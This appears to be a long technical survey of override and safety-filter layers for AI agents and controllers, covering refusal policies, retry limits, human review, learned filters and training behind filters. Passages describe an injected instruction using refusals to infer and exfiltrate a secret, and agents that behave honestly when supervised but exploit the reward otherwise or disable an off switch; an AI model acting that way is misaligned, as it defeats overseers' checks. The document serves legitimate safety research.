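The supervisor refuses a safe step if the agent would need more calls to finish after taking it than it needs now. In the example, the supervisor closes the room exactly when *b* > *a*. If the designer counts only refusals, refusing is worthwhile only when the step would raise the expected number of remaining refusals by more than 1, and the condition becomes *b*(2 − *a*) > 1.

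The rule can only take permissions away from a supervisor that is already safe, so the resulting supervisor is safe whatever the agent does. Gu and Zhu also prove that it permits the most of all the least intrusive supervisors. Finding it takes time polynomial in the number of states, given an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action.

They apply the rule to their release agent, which has to run tests and a security scan, in either order, before it asks for approval. Suppose that after the tests but before the scan, the agent asks to start the rollout with probability *h*. The supervisor refuses these requests because nobody has approved anything yet. If *h* is above 43/60, or about 0.72, the rule makes the scan go first, so the agent is never in the state where it has run the tests but not the scan. At *h* = 0.9, premature requests add an expected 4.4 refusals per run if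 the order is free and 1.2 if the scan goes first. At *h* = 0.98, they add 24.4 and 1.2. But if the agent is equally likely to ask early after either check, fixing the order gains nothing.

Halting can also be worse than waiting. If an incident freezes releases during a rollout, the agent can abort the rollout or wait for the freeze to end. While it waits, it may repeatedly ask to publish and be refused. With the event rates Gu and Zhu chose, waiting is better if the designer counts an aborted release as worse than about 6.3 refusals. In that case, the rule refuses the agent's request to abort.

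The rule's weakness is that it needs a model of the agent. Suppose the designer believes that *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, and so closes the room. If the true values are *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01, the agent nearly always wants to enter the room and nearly always behaves well inside it. The mistake endangers nobody, but closing the room then requires 100 calls on average, while leaving it open would have required 2.

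### Whether agents learn from a refusal

Gu and Zhu assume that the agent does not adapt after a refusal, so its next proposal is exactly as likely to be bad as the last one. They also assume that the layer never reveals which actions it would accept. They acknowledge that a real agent may instead change course, repeat the same request forever, or give up.

These differences can affect whether closing the room helps and by how much. Again with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, an agent that never repeats a refused request needs 1.95 calls on average with the room open and 1.5 with it closed, a gap of 0.45 calls instead of four. An agent that always repeats a refused request never finishes once the supervisor has refused it. This happens in 45% of runs with the room open and 50% with it closed, so the permissive supervisor is slightly better for this agent. Closing the room has a large advantage only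 for agents between these two, which eventually try something else by chance.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do after a refusal. They put an override layer over five Qwen models acting as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. In one condition, the agent received only a notice that the layer had not executed its call. In the other, the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

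A model with 2 billion parameters attempted each denied action about 1.9 times when given a bare refusal and 1.4 times when given reasons. Across all five models, reasons reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that an agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Agents completed 68.9% of tasks with bare refusals and 70.9% with reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. These agents soon stopped retrying denied actions, but they seldom met the missing requirement and completed them.

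Agents also differ greatly in how they respond. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studied a search tool that refused to answer instead of returning irrelevant passages. When the collection contained no answer, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 said so for 24.4% of questions with the ordinary tool and 83.7% when the tool refused. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The experiment did not test retries of forbidden actions, but it suggests that a supervisor tuned to one model's reaction may work badly for another, and that a more capable model will not necessarily respond more strongly to a refusal.

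Giving reasons is risky because it reveals something about what the layer would accept. Gu and Zhu warn that even a bare refusal leaks information. An injected instruction can make the agent try a protected action, infer a secret from the refusal, and then send that secret out through a permitted call. A detailed explanation may reveal to an attacker in one step what would otherwise take many attempts to learn. Reasons are therefore most useful where the agent's errors are unintentional, such as forgetting to ask for confirmation.

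### The nearest safe request

Projection requires a measure of how close two commands are, and most software commands have none. Sankar and colleagues supply one for some commands by listing the edits that preserve what the user wanted. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the nearest safe command is to spend 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. Their program searches the list for an edit and proves that the policy permits the edited command.

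They ran the search on 1,613 refusals recorded in their experiments. Only 252 came from a wrong value in the call, the kind of error an edit can fix. The others needed an earlier step, the customer's approval, a different tool or no call at all. The program found a provably safe edit for 88 of the 252, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these edits redirected a refund to the original payment method.

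In 22 of the 88 cases the agent later made the same change on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. That suggests the edits are often right, though agents that corrected themselves may already have been doing better on their tasks. The search took place after the experiments, so no agent received any of these edits. Even if all the edits were right, they would cover only about one refusal in eighteen, so a layer over this kind of agent still needs another option for the rest.

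### Limiting retries and calling a person

Deployed systems limit how long an agent can keep asking after a denial. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a reviewer that checks the coding agent Codex, a denied agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews, the system aborts the agent's turn. The second limit is needed to stop an agent that alternates harmless and forbidden requests, because any approved action resets the count of consecutive denials.

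Anthropic uses a similar rule in Claude Code. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

In Gu and Zhu's example, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, a limit of three consecutive refusals would stop 36% of runs when the room is open and 12.5% when it is closed. With *b* = 0.2, it would stop 0.4% when the room is open and 12.5% when it is closed. A limit on retries therefore limits the harm from a badly chosen supervisor, but the choice still leads to interrupted tasks.

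A layer can also respond differently to a bad method and a bad goal. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the guardrail can either return the plan to the agent for revision or reject the whole task. If it rejects the task, the agent must stop calling tools and explain to the user why it cannot comply. This avoids retrying a request that no change of method would make acceptable.

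If the layer works well, few decisions reach a person. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and 720 went to the automatic reviewer, which denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

People are poor at reviewing a long series of requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester approved, and in only 6 cases the tester rejected a command that the classifier allowed. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

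The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. Even so, the decline within a session shows that each needless handover makes the next one less reliable. The decline also raises a doubt about handing over after three blocks in a row. A session with that many is more likely than most to contain a dangerous request, and the system then passes the decision to a human reviewer, when reviewers in this study missed most dangerous requests. A person who sees a prompt straight after a run of blocks may check it more carefully than someone who has clicked through fifty routine prompts, but the study did not test this.

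People seem to examine larger decisions more closely. Anthropic's users approve nearly every request to run a single command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, though this may be because plans give them more to disagree with. Still, a designer who has to rely on people would do better to bring them a few substantial decisions than many small ones.

### Correcting early in order to correct less

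For machines in motion, asking the policy again usually takes too long, so the layer changes the command itself. A filter that makes the smallest change at each step can still make large changes in total. Suppose the policy lets the car coast towards the wall at 20 m/s. The least restrictive layer does nothing until the car is 40 metres away, then brakes at 5 m/s² for four seconds. A layer that steps in at 80 metres can brake at 2.5 m/s² for eight seconds. If intrusion is measured by the square of the change in the command, summed over time, as is usual for these filters, the first layer's total is 5² × 4 = 100 and the second's is 2.5² × 8 = 50. If it is measured by how long the layer is in control, the second layer is more intrusive.

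Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, built a filter that takes later corrections into account. It uses a small neural network *W*(*x*), trained to estimate the total squared correction that the filter will still have to make from state *x* if it chooses well from then on. For each possible command *u*, the filter computes the excess

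*e*(*u*) = |*u* − *u*ₚ|² + *W*(next) − *W*(now),

where *u*ₚ is the policy's command. If *W* were exact, the excess would be zero for the best command and positive for any command that saves effort now at a greater cost later. The filter then solves

minimise ½|*u* − *u*ₚ|² + 10*σ*² subject to *h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·*h*(now), *e*(*u*) ≤ *σ* and *σ* ≥ 0.

The filter must meet the barrier condition on *h* exactly, but the condition on the excess is soft, so the filter can always satisfy it by increasing *σ* and accepting the penalty. The new filter therefore has a solution whenever the ordinary barrier filter has one, whatever the learned network outputs. If *W* is badly wrong, the filter may make needless corrections, but every command it issues still meets the barrier condition.

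Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to fly past two spherical obstacles to a goal. In one run, the drone started at rest and the controller's first command met the barrier condition, so an ordinary barrier filter passed it on unchanged. The new filter changed the command, which incurred a penalty of 0.72 but reduced the predicted penalty for later corrections by 0.70. Over the whole run, the penalties for corrections totaled 218.0 with the ordinary filter and 93.6 with the new one. The best solution found by a slow offline search had a total penalty of 74.4.

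The results over 100 starting positions that they had not used in training were similar.

| Filter | Mean total correction | Saving | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | none | 0.3 ms |
| With learned future cost | 101.3 | 49.5% | 3.3 ms |
| Predictive, 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 58.2% | 25.0 ms |

The learned filter had a lower cost than the ordinary one from every start, and two other networks trained from different random starting points reduced the cost by 50.6% and 49.2%. Planning ahead at every step reduced it further but took over seven times as much computing time. Every run was safe and reached the goal. In the run described above, the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle also increased from 6 to 22 centimetres, although the barrier condition was the same.

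The filter also gives an upper bound on its own cost. At every step the squared correction is at most *W*(now) − *W*(next) + *σ*. When these inequalities are added up over a run, the intermediate values of *W* cancel, and the total is at most

*W*(start) − *W*(end) + the sum of all the *σ*.

In the same run this bound was 100.7, which was enough to prove an improvement on the ordinary filter's 218.0 without knowing how accurate *W* was. However, the bound is available only after the run and does not guarantee that the filter will do better next time.

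The experiment used one fixed controller and the same two obstacles throughout. *W* estimates the corrections that controller will need, so replacing the controller means retraining *W*. As with Gu and Zhu's rule, keeping the system safe does not require knowledge of the policy, but reducing intrusiveness over a whole task does. If the policy changes often, the estimate may be outdated and do little to reduce intrusiveness.

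### Why a better fallback can wait longer

A layer has to act while its fallback still works, so a better fallback lets it wait longer, which makes it more permissive without making it less safe. Suppose the obstacle is a parked car and the next lane is empty. At 20 m/s, a fallback that can swerve sideways at 5 m/s² needs 0.9 seconds to move over by 2 metres, so the layer could wait until the parked car is about 18 metres away. Full braking would have to start 40 metres away.

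Pandya and colleagues trained a fallback and a monitor together for language-model agents. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight language model. It reads a text description of the situation *z* and gives each possible action *u* a score *Q*(*z*, *u*), which estimates how far from failure the system will stay if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. ReGuard uses this score both as the monitor in the usual replacement rule and to choose the fallback, which is the highest-scoring action.

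They trained the score by trial and error in a simulator, using the rule

*Q*(*z*, *u*) = 0.01·*l*(next) + 0.99·min{ *l*(next), max over *u*′ of *Q*(next, *u*′) },

where *l* is the clearance from failure. This is nearly the equation for the value function in reachability. The small extra weight on the next state's clearance makes the repeated updates settle on one answer. The simulator supplies the real clearance after every action, so ReGuard learns from consequences and not from labels that say which text looks dangerous.

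In the main test, the agent steered a car with no brakes past two obstacles at a constant 10 m/s. Every half second, it chose to go left, right or straight. For this task, Pandya and colleagues extended the training rule so that the fallback also learned to reach the end of the track. They first let each candidate fallback do all the driving.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
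| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The untrained models are well behind current ones, so the table is weak evidence of how today's best models would drive. It does show that a very small model can learn a useful fallback if its training signal comes from actual outcomes.

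Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as an override layer over three Llama agents and compared it with a guardrail that can only stop the agent. They made the stopping guardrail by retraining Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. The same copy of ReGuard gave all three agents their highest success rate. The stopping guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation before the crash, an option a real car without brakes would not have. Its success rate was no higher than with no guardrail.

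Adding a fallback to the stopping guardrail did not help much either, even with one that reached the goal 81.9% of the time when it did all the driving, because the override can come too late. The car covers 5 metres between decisions, and its minimum turning radius is 12 metres. If it is heading for the middle of an obstacle with a radius of 10 metres, it has to start turning at least √(22² − 12²) − 10, or about 8.4 metres, from the edge. A monitor that looks only one decision ahead flags the danger at 5 metres, when even a perfect driver would crash. A designer therefore has to choose the fallback and the timing of the override together.

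A milder form of the same problem appears if the monitor overestimates its own fallback. ReGuard wrongly flagged only 1% of the actions from which an ideal fallback could still have recovered. But it flagged only 56% of the actions that led to failure despite its own attempt to recover. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The layer is permissive partly because it assumes the fallback can perform manoeuvres that it can't, and it has no formal guarantee to correct this. A designer could test how often the fallback fails from states close to the override threshold, then add a margin to cover those failures.

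Pandya and colleagues also tested ReGuard in a simulated online shop, where the agent had to get a cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without the training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, so a general model may already be an adequate fallback for familiar tasks, though eight carts are too few to be sure.

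Sometimes the fallback can act only through a person. Pandya and colleagues simulated a driver with a second language model and had ReGuard give advice whenever the driver's intended action looked unsafe. The driver reached the goal in 44.9% of runs alone and in 64.2% with advice. A driver who listened only to urgent warnings improved from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard had already received the correct steering direction, so these runs tested only whether it could persuade the driver. The second driver still failed in 57.1% of runs with advice, so a layer that can only advise has to step in earlier than one that can take control.

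## Training the policy with or without the override layer

The calculations so far have taken the policy as given. When a policy learns by trial and error, its designer can also choose whether to train it with the override layer in place. The designer can train the policy without the layer, usually in a simulator, and add the layer at deployment. The other option is to pass every action through the layer from the start of training and deploy the two together.

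A small example shows why this matters. Two motors share a supply of 1 unit of power, and ideally each would get 1 unit. If they get *u*₁ and *u*₂, the loss is

(*u*₁ − 1)² + 9(*u*₂ − 1)²,

so a shortfall in the second motor matters nine times as much. A policy trained without the layer learns to ask for (1, 1), twice what the supply can deliver. The loss then depends on how the layer corrects the request.

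| Correction | Power delivered | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement, with a fallback that switches both motors off | (0, 0) | 10 |
| Projection onto the closest safe action | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Best safe action | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 |

Projection does much better than this fallback, but the closest safe action is still not the best one. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that this is a general problem. For policies trained with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action and picks the highest, they recommend searching for the highest-value action among the safe ones. Here that gives (0.1, 0.9) directly. But the layer then needs the policy's own value estimates, so it is no longer independent of how the policy works. Training with the layer in place can reach the same result without those estimates.

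### Learning behind a perfect filter

The theorem of Oh and colleagues makes this precise. Write φ(*s*, *a*) for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes *a* in state *s*. The proof uses two properties of the least restrictive layer, or *perfect filter*:

1. φ(*s*, *a*) always keeps the next state inside the largest safe set.
2. φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* would do so by itself.

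The filter can substitute any safe action. In the *filtered decision process*, proposing *a* in state *s* gives the same reward and transitions as taking φ(*s*, *a*), so the filter is part of the policy's environment.

Let *V*(*s*) be the largest total reward that a policy can expect from state *s*, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ < 1. In the filtered process,

*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ·E[*V*(next state)] }.

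For a policy that may choose only safe actions and has no filter,

*V*(*s*) = max over safe *a* of { *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ·E[*V*(next state)] }.

The filter turns every proposal into a safe action (the first property), so the first maximum cannot exceed the second. Every safe action is also available in the filtered process (the second property), so the first maximum cannot be smaller. The two equations are therefore the same, and because γ < 1 they have only one solution. A policy that is optimal behind the filter achieves the same return as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on at deployment. In the motor example, training behind either kind of layer can reduce the loss to 0.9, since the policy can learn to propose (0.1, 0.9).

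The theorem assumes that the filter uses the exact largest safe set, that every training run starts inside that set, and that the environment, the rewards and the filter never change. It also assumes that the learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem of this kind, which usually requires enough exploration. The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a small wheeled robot. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a target without hitting four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle inside the walls. They compared two filters that shared a learned fallback. The rollout filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action if the robot could then stop safely. The value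 filter used a neural network's estimate of how safe the robot was.

The two baselines had no filter. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm, any collision ended the run. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limited the average amount of violation. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

No run with the rollout filter had any violations. The value filter had some, though fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both filtered policies ended with about the same return as SAC, while CPO was well behind and caught up only with much longer training. On Circle, the policy trained with the rollout filter learned fastest and reached a clearly higher return than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped more there because driving faster makes hitting the wall more likely, so an unfiltered policy wastes more of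 its training on crashes.

These results support the practical recipe more than the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The rollout filter was safe but may have been too strict, and the value filter let some failures through. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for the value filter and kept the ones with the best results, which overstates its performance. They did not test a policy trained without the filter and then placed behind it, which is the comparison a designer would most want.

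### Filters that are too strict, changing or flawed

If a filter is too strict but fixed, the same proof works with a smaller set of actions. Training finds the best policy the filter permits, but it cannot recover actions the filter rules out. With a fixed 20-metre margin, for example, the car cannot stop at the loading bay, however it is trained.

A filter that changes during training falls outside the theorem. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) learn the filter and the policy together in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Their filter avoids failures and any region where its learned model of the system is uncertain, so it starts out strict and loosens as data comes in. After each round, they retrain both filter and policy from scratch. On a simulated cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole) and a simulated walking robot, this reduced failures during training by a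 factor of at least 100 compared with established methods, with equal or better performance. So a changing filter can work well in practice, but it requires repeated training.

A flawed filter is a bigger problem, because training may teach the policy to exploit the flaw. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned action filter. They also built a small test in which an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In either task, the agent can do the work honestly or exploit a mistake in the reward. Before a real run, a supervisor simulates the policy and aborts the run if the policy exploits the mistake in simulation.

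| Learning method | What the trained policy does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | chooses the real task, tries to exploit it, and is stopped | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | chooses the simulated task, which has no supervisor, and exploits it | 1 |
| (Honest work on the real task) | | 2 |
| Evolution strategies | behaves honestly in simulation and exploits the real task | 3 |

Each method gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies, which adjust a policy using only the total reward it earns, found the way past the supervisor. Q-learning did not, because in this test it recorded the action the system executed, so it attributed the −3 to the abort and kept rating exploitation highly. Langlois and Everitt argue that this failure is preferable because it shows the overseer that something is wrong with the reward.

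The designer can influence how a policy responds to overrides by choosing which action to record. If the training data contain the proposed action, as in Oh and colleagues' filtered process, the policy learns to take the layer into account. If they contain the executed action, a policy trained with Q-learning tends to ignore the layer. It then has no incentive to evade the layer, but it may also ignore changes to its actions that it should avoid. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. The Q-learning agent ignored this effect and drank the whisky, while agents trained with evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled their off switch in a companion test.

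Langlois and Everitt's result for Q-learning also requires the system to execute every action repeatedly. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action, so a Q-learner that records executed actions must estimate the value of unsafe ones without trying them. If an estimate is too high, the policy will keep proposing that action.

### Unsafe proposals that cost nothing

Even with a perfect filter, an optimal policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, because reward in the filtered process depends on the executed action. Suppose the motor policy proposes (0.6, 1.4). Projection subtracts 0.5 from each component, which leaves (0.1, 0.9), the best safe action. Proposing (0.1, 0.9) directly would earn the same reward, so training does not favor the safe proposal over the unsafe one.

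The two policies perform differently once the layer fails or the designer changes it. If the layer fails, the first policy draws twice the power that the supply can deliver. If the designer replaces projection with the fallback that switches both motors off, the first policy's loss rises from 0.9 to 10. Neither change affects the second policy. A layer that only refuses is a partial exception, because a refused request wastes a step and the policy therefore loses a little by making one.

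Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect *action aliasing* and show that it can also hold up learning. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each action is, and then shift the policy towards actions the critic rates higher. If all the unsafe proposals along a line lead to the same executed action, an accurate critic rates them the same, so its ratings don't shift the policy either way along that line. In the paper's example of balancing a quadrotor, the best action was inside the safe set, but the policy's proposals started outside it and were still outside after 50 updates. The filter therefore kept executing actions at the edge of the set. Replacement loses even more information than projection because the executed action doesn't depend on the proposal.

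In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how dependent a policy can become on a safety filter. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the drone's position limits, so following it exactly would break a constraint. They trained some policies without a filter and others with a predictive filter, then flew each policy with the filter on and off. The highest possible return was 250.

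| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Jerkiness, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

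No policy broke a constraint with the filter on, but all of them did with it off. Turning the filter off also left the policies trained with a filter and a weak penalty unable to fly the path. The policies trained without a filter did better when it was off, since they could then follow the path outside the limits.

### Penalising corrections

The penalty in the table is the usual remedy for action aliasing. It gives the policy the reward

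*r* − *w*·|*u*ₚ − *u*|²,

where *u*ₚ is the proposed command, *u* is the executed one and *w* is the weight of the penalty. In the motor example, asking for (0.6, 1.4) now costs an extra 0.5*w*, while asking for (0.1, 0.9) costs nothing extra. The policy also learns to avoid situations in which the layer will have to correct it later, so the penalty reduces intrusiveness over the whole task.

In the drone test, the return fell from 214.1 to 202.4 as the penalty weight rose from 1 to 100. With a perfect filter, the penalty should be harmless at any weight, because the best safe policy never needs correcting and so is never penalized. A likely reason for the drop is that policies explore by adding random noise to their actions. If a policy aims at (0.1, 0.9), exactly on the power limit, the noise takes it over the limit about half the time, and it incurs the penalty. A heavy penalty therefore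 trains the policy to aim below the limit.

Markgraf and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When the algorithm explored through random actions, penalties helped greatly in balancing a pendulum or a quadrotor, where the safest behaviour is also close to the best. They helped slightly in managing a building's heating and hurt slightly in steering past obstacles, where the best route runs close to the unsafe region.

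An alternative is to build the filter into the policy and calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. Gros and colleagues derive the correction the learning rule then needs. The blind spot remains, however. When a barrier filter overrides a command in one dimension, a slightly different proposal produces the same executed command, so the calculated effect of the change is zero. Markgraf and colleagues found that this method alone sometimes failed to converge. With an added penalty, it matched or beat the simpler arrangement but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

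Penalties also reduce chattering, the rapid flipping between the policy's command and the filter's correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure it by how fast the commands change, which the table lists as jerkiness. Training with the filter and a penalty of 1 cut jerkiness by more than half compared with training with neither, and larger penalties cut it further. Oh and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee smooth commands, because an optimal policy may still chatter unless the reward penalizes jerky commands.

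Much of the improvement seems to come from teaching the policy about the constraints, whether through the filter or a penalty. In the simulation, a policy trained without the filter but penalised for violations came within 2% of the best return, a gap much smaller than the variation between flights. Results were similar in flights with a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone. With the filter on, the return was 263.5 for a policy trained with neither filter nor penalty, 311.7 for one penalised for violations, and 316.1 for the best one trained with the filter. The policy penalised for violations also gave the smoothest commands.

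Training with the filter has a much clearer advantage in safety and in the amount of experience needed. In simulation, policies trained without it broke constraints in 67% to 83% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for those trained with it. The remaining violations occurred because the filter treated its limits as soft so that it could always find an answer. In a separate comparison, combining the filter with safe starting positions cut the number of steps needed to reach a return of 200 by a factor of 2.5. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so needing fewer steps matters most where trials are slow or expensive.

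### Gradual handover

Another way to preserve the learning signal is to hand over control gradually. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the policy's action with that of a safe controller:

executed action = (1 − λ)·(policy's action) + λ·(safe action).

The weight λ depends on a safety score *m*, which is 1 deep inside the safe set and 0 at the edge:

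λ = (*e*^(*p*(1 − *m*)) − 1) / (*e*^*p* − 1).

A higher *p* delays the handover to the safe controller. Halfway to the edge, at *m* = 0.5, the safe controller has 38% of the control if *p* = 1 but less than 1% if *p* = 10. At the edge it has full control in both cases. Everywhere else the policy's proposal still affects the executed action, so the policy can learn from the result. The random noise used for exploration also shrinks as λ rises.

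Cao and colleagues compared this system, AutoSafe, with a replacement layer that switches abruptly and a projection layer based on control barrier functions. They ran each method with five random seeds. Each cell shows average return, with the number of safety violations in brackets.

| Task | Replacement | Projection | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 (0) | 448.2 (43.8) | 477.7 (0) |
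| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 (0) | −143.4 (13.4) | −131.2 (0) |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 17.5 (50) | 132.4 (876.6) | 740.8 (0) |
| Walking a four-legged robot | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 12.9 (17,502) | 2,015.2 (0) |

AutoSafe had no violations in any task and was far better at flying the quadrotor. Replacement was slightly better at regulating glucose, and the difference for the walking robot was small compared with the variation between runs. Projection had many violations, so those filters were far from perfect, and the table is only weak evidence against projection in general. The table also doesn't include a replacement layer with a penalty for corrections, which might have closed some of the gap.

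A separate test shows more directly how an abrupt handover can hinder learning. The safe controller always brought the cart back to the centre, while the policy had to hold it either at the centre or 0.1 or 0.2 metres away. When the policy's target was off-centre, the abrupt layer's interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, and the critic's errors grew sharply. With the gradual handover, the policy kept relying less on the safe controller.

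Gradual handover makes the layer less permissive, since it alters actions well inside the safe set. AutoSafe partly offsets this by learning *p* together with the policy. In the cart test, *p* rose as the target moved further from the centre, giving the safe controller less influence where it conflicted more with the task. Training for reward therefore also weakens the layer's influence before the edge of the safe set, and only the full takeover at the edge stays fixed. Mixing also requires actions that can be usefully averaged, such as motor commands, which rules out choices such as whether to delete a file.

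### Choosing a training arrangement

The layer has to be on during training if the policy must learn on a physical machine, or anywhere else that failures do real harm. It is then usually worth adding a moderately weighted penalty for corrections, unless the best behaviour lies at the edge of what the layer allows. Gradual handover is an option for machines whose policy stops improving because the layer intervenes too often.

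In a simulator, where crashes are harmless, the designer can also train without the layer and penalise violations directly. A policy trained this way lost little performance on the real drone. This method suits a policy that will work behind several different layers, or behind one that engineers expect to revise, because the policy cannot become dependent on a layer it has never used. It also gives a reward-maximising algorithm no chance to learn to get around the layer during training.

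Oh and colleagues' theorem supports training with the layer and no penalty, but this makes sense only if the layer is reliable enough for the whole system to depend on it. The designer cannot judge from normal operation how much the system depends on the layer. The drone policies trained with penalties of 0.1 and 10 scored almost the same with the filter on, but when it was switched off, the policy trained with the 0.1 penalty could no longer fly the path. A designer who trains a policy behind a layer should therefore also test the policy in a simulator with the layer switched off.

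## Checking whether the policy works at the edge of what is allowed

A policy can perform well with its override layer off and still stay at the edge of the allowed set whenever the layer is on. This *boundary operation* matters because a small mistake about where the edge lies then affects every step instead of a few. The reward is usually the cause. A layer that intervenes as little as possible doesn't cause boundary operation, but it does let the policy follow the reward up to the edge.

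### Why the best permitted choice is often on the limit

Suppose a policy chooses a speed and the layer permits any speed up to *c*. If the reward keeps rising with speed up to *c*, the best permitted speed is *c*, because any lower speed earns less.

The argument works for any *c*, so the policy still tends to settle at the edge when the designer adds a margin. If the designer subtracts a margin *m*, the best permitted speed becomes *c* − *m*, and the policy settles there instead.

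A policy has no tendency to work at the edge of what is allowed if its reward peaks before the limit. For example, if a delivery van earns the most by driving at 22 because going faster wastes fuel, it will drive at 22 whether the limit is 30 or 25, and only a limit below 22 will slow it down.

The same is true of the two motors that share a supply of 1 unit. The best way to divide the power between them uses all of it, whereas with a supply of 3 units it would leave one unit unused. Holding back a margin of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.9 to about 1.09 with the small supply and doesn't change it with the large one. A margin therefore worsens performance only when the policy would otherwise have operated inside it, and those are also the only cases where the margin protects anything.

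Many software tasks resemble the van. An agent rewarded for publishing releases quickly has a reason to go as close as it can to breaking every rule that delays a release, whereas an agent correcting a spelling mistake has no reason to go near a rule about deleting databases, however capable it is.

### A speed limit of 30

On a road with a limit of 30, a policy that picks speeds at random between 0 and 30 spends about 7% of its time within 2 units of the limit, while a policy that maximises speed spends all of its time there.

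Suppose the layer has only an estimate of each road's true limit, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of 1. Driving at the estimate breaks the true limit on half of all roads, while driving 2 below it does so on about 2.3%. The random policy runs much less risk behind the same layer.

| Share of driving above the true limit | Layer permits speeds up to the estimate | Layer permits speeds up to 2 below it |
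|---|---|---|
| Random speeds | 1.3% | 0.03% |
| Highest permitted speed | 50% | 2.3% |

With no margin, the fast policy is above the true limit almost 40 times as often as the random policy. The fast policy needs a margin of about 2.2 to be as safe as the random policy is with none. A designer who tests a layer with a weak policy can badly underestimate the margin a strong policy needs.

If the layer's estimate of the limit on a road is too high, the fast policy is always above the true limit there, so driving longer on the same road doesn't average the error out.

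### How a capable policy finds the mistakes

The fast policy has so far taken whatever road it was given. A more capable policy may compare several roads and choose the one with the highest permitted speed. If every road has a true limit of 30, the permitted speeds differ only because of errors in the layer's estimates, so the policy picks the road with the highest estimate. With ten roads, that estimate is on average 1.5 too high.

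| Roads to choose from | Chance of breaking the true limit with a margin of 2 | Margin that keeps the chance at 2.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 21% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 90% | 3.5 |

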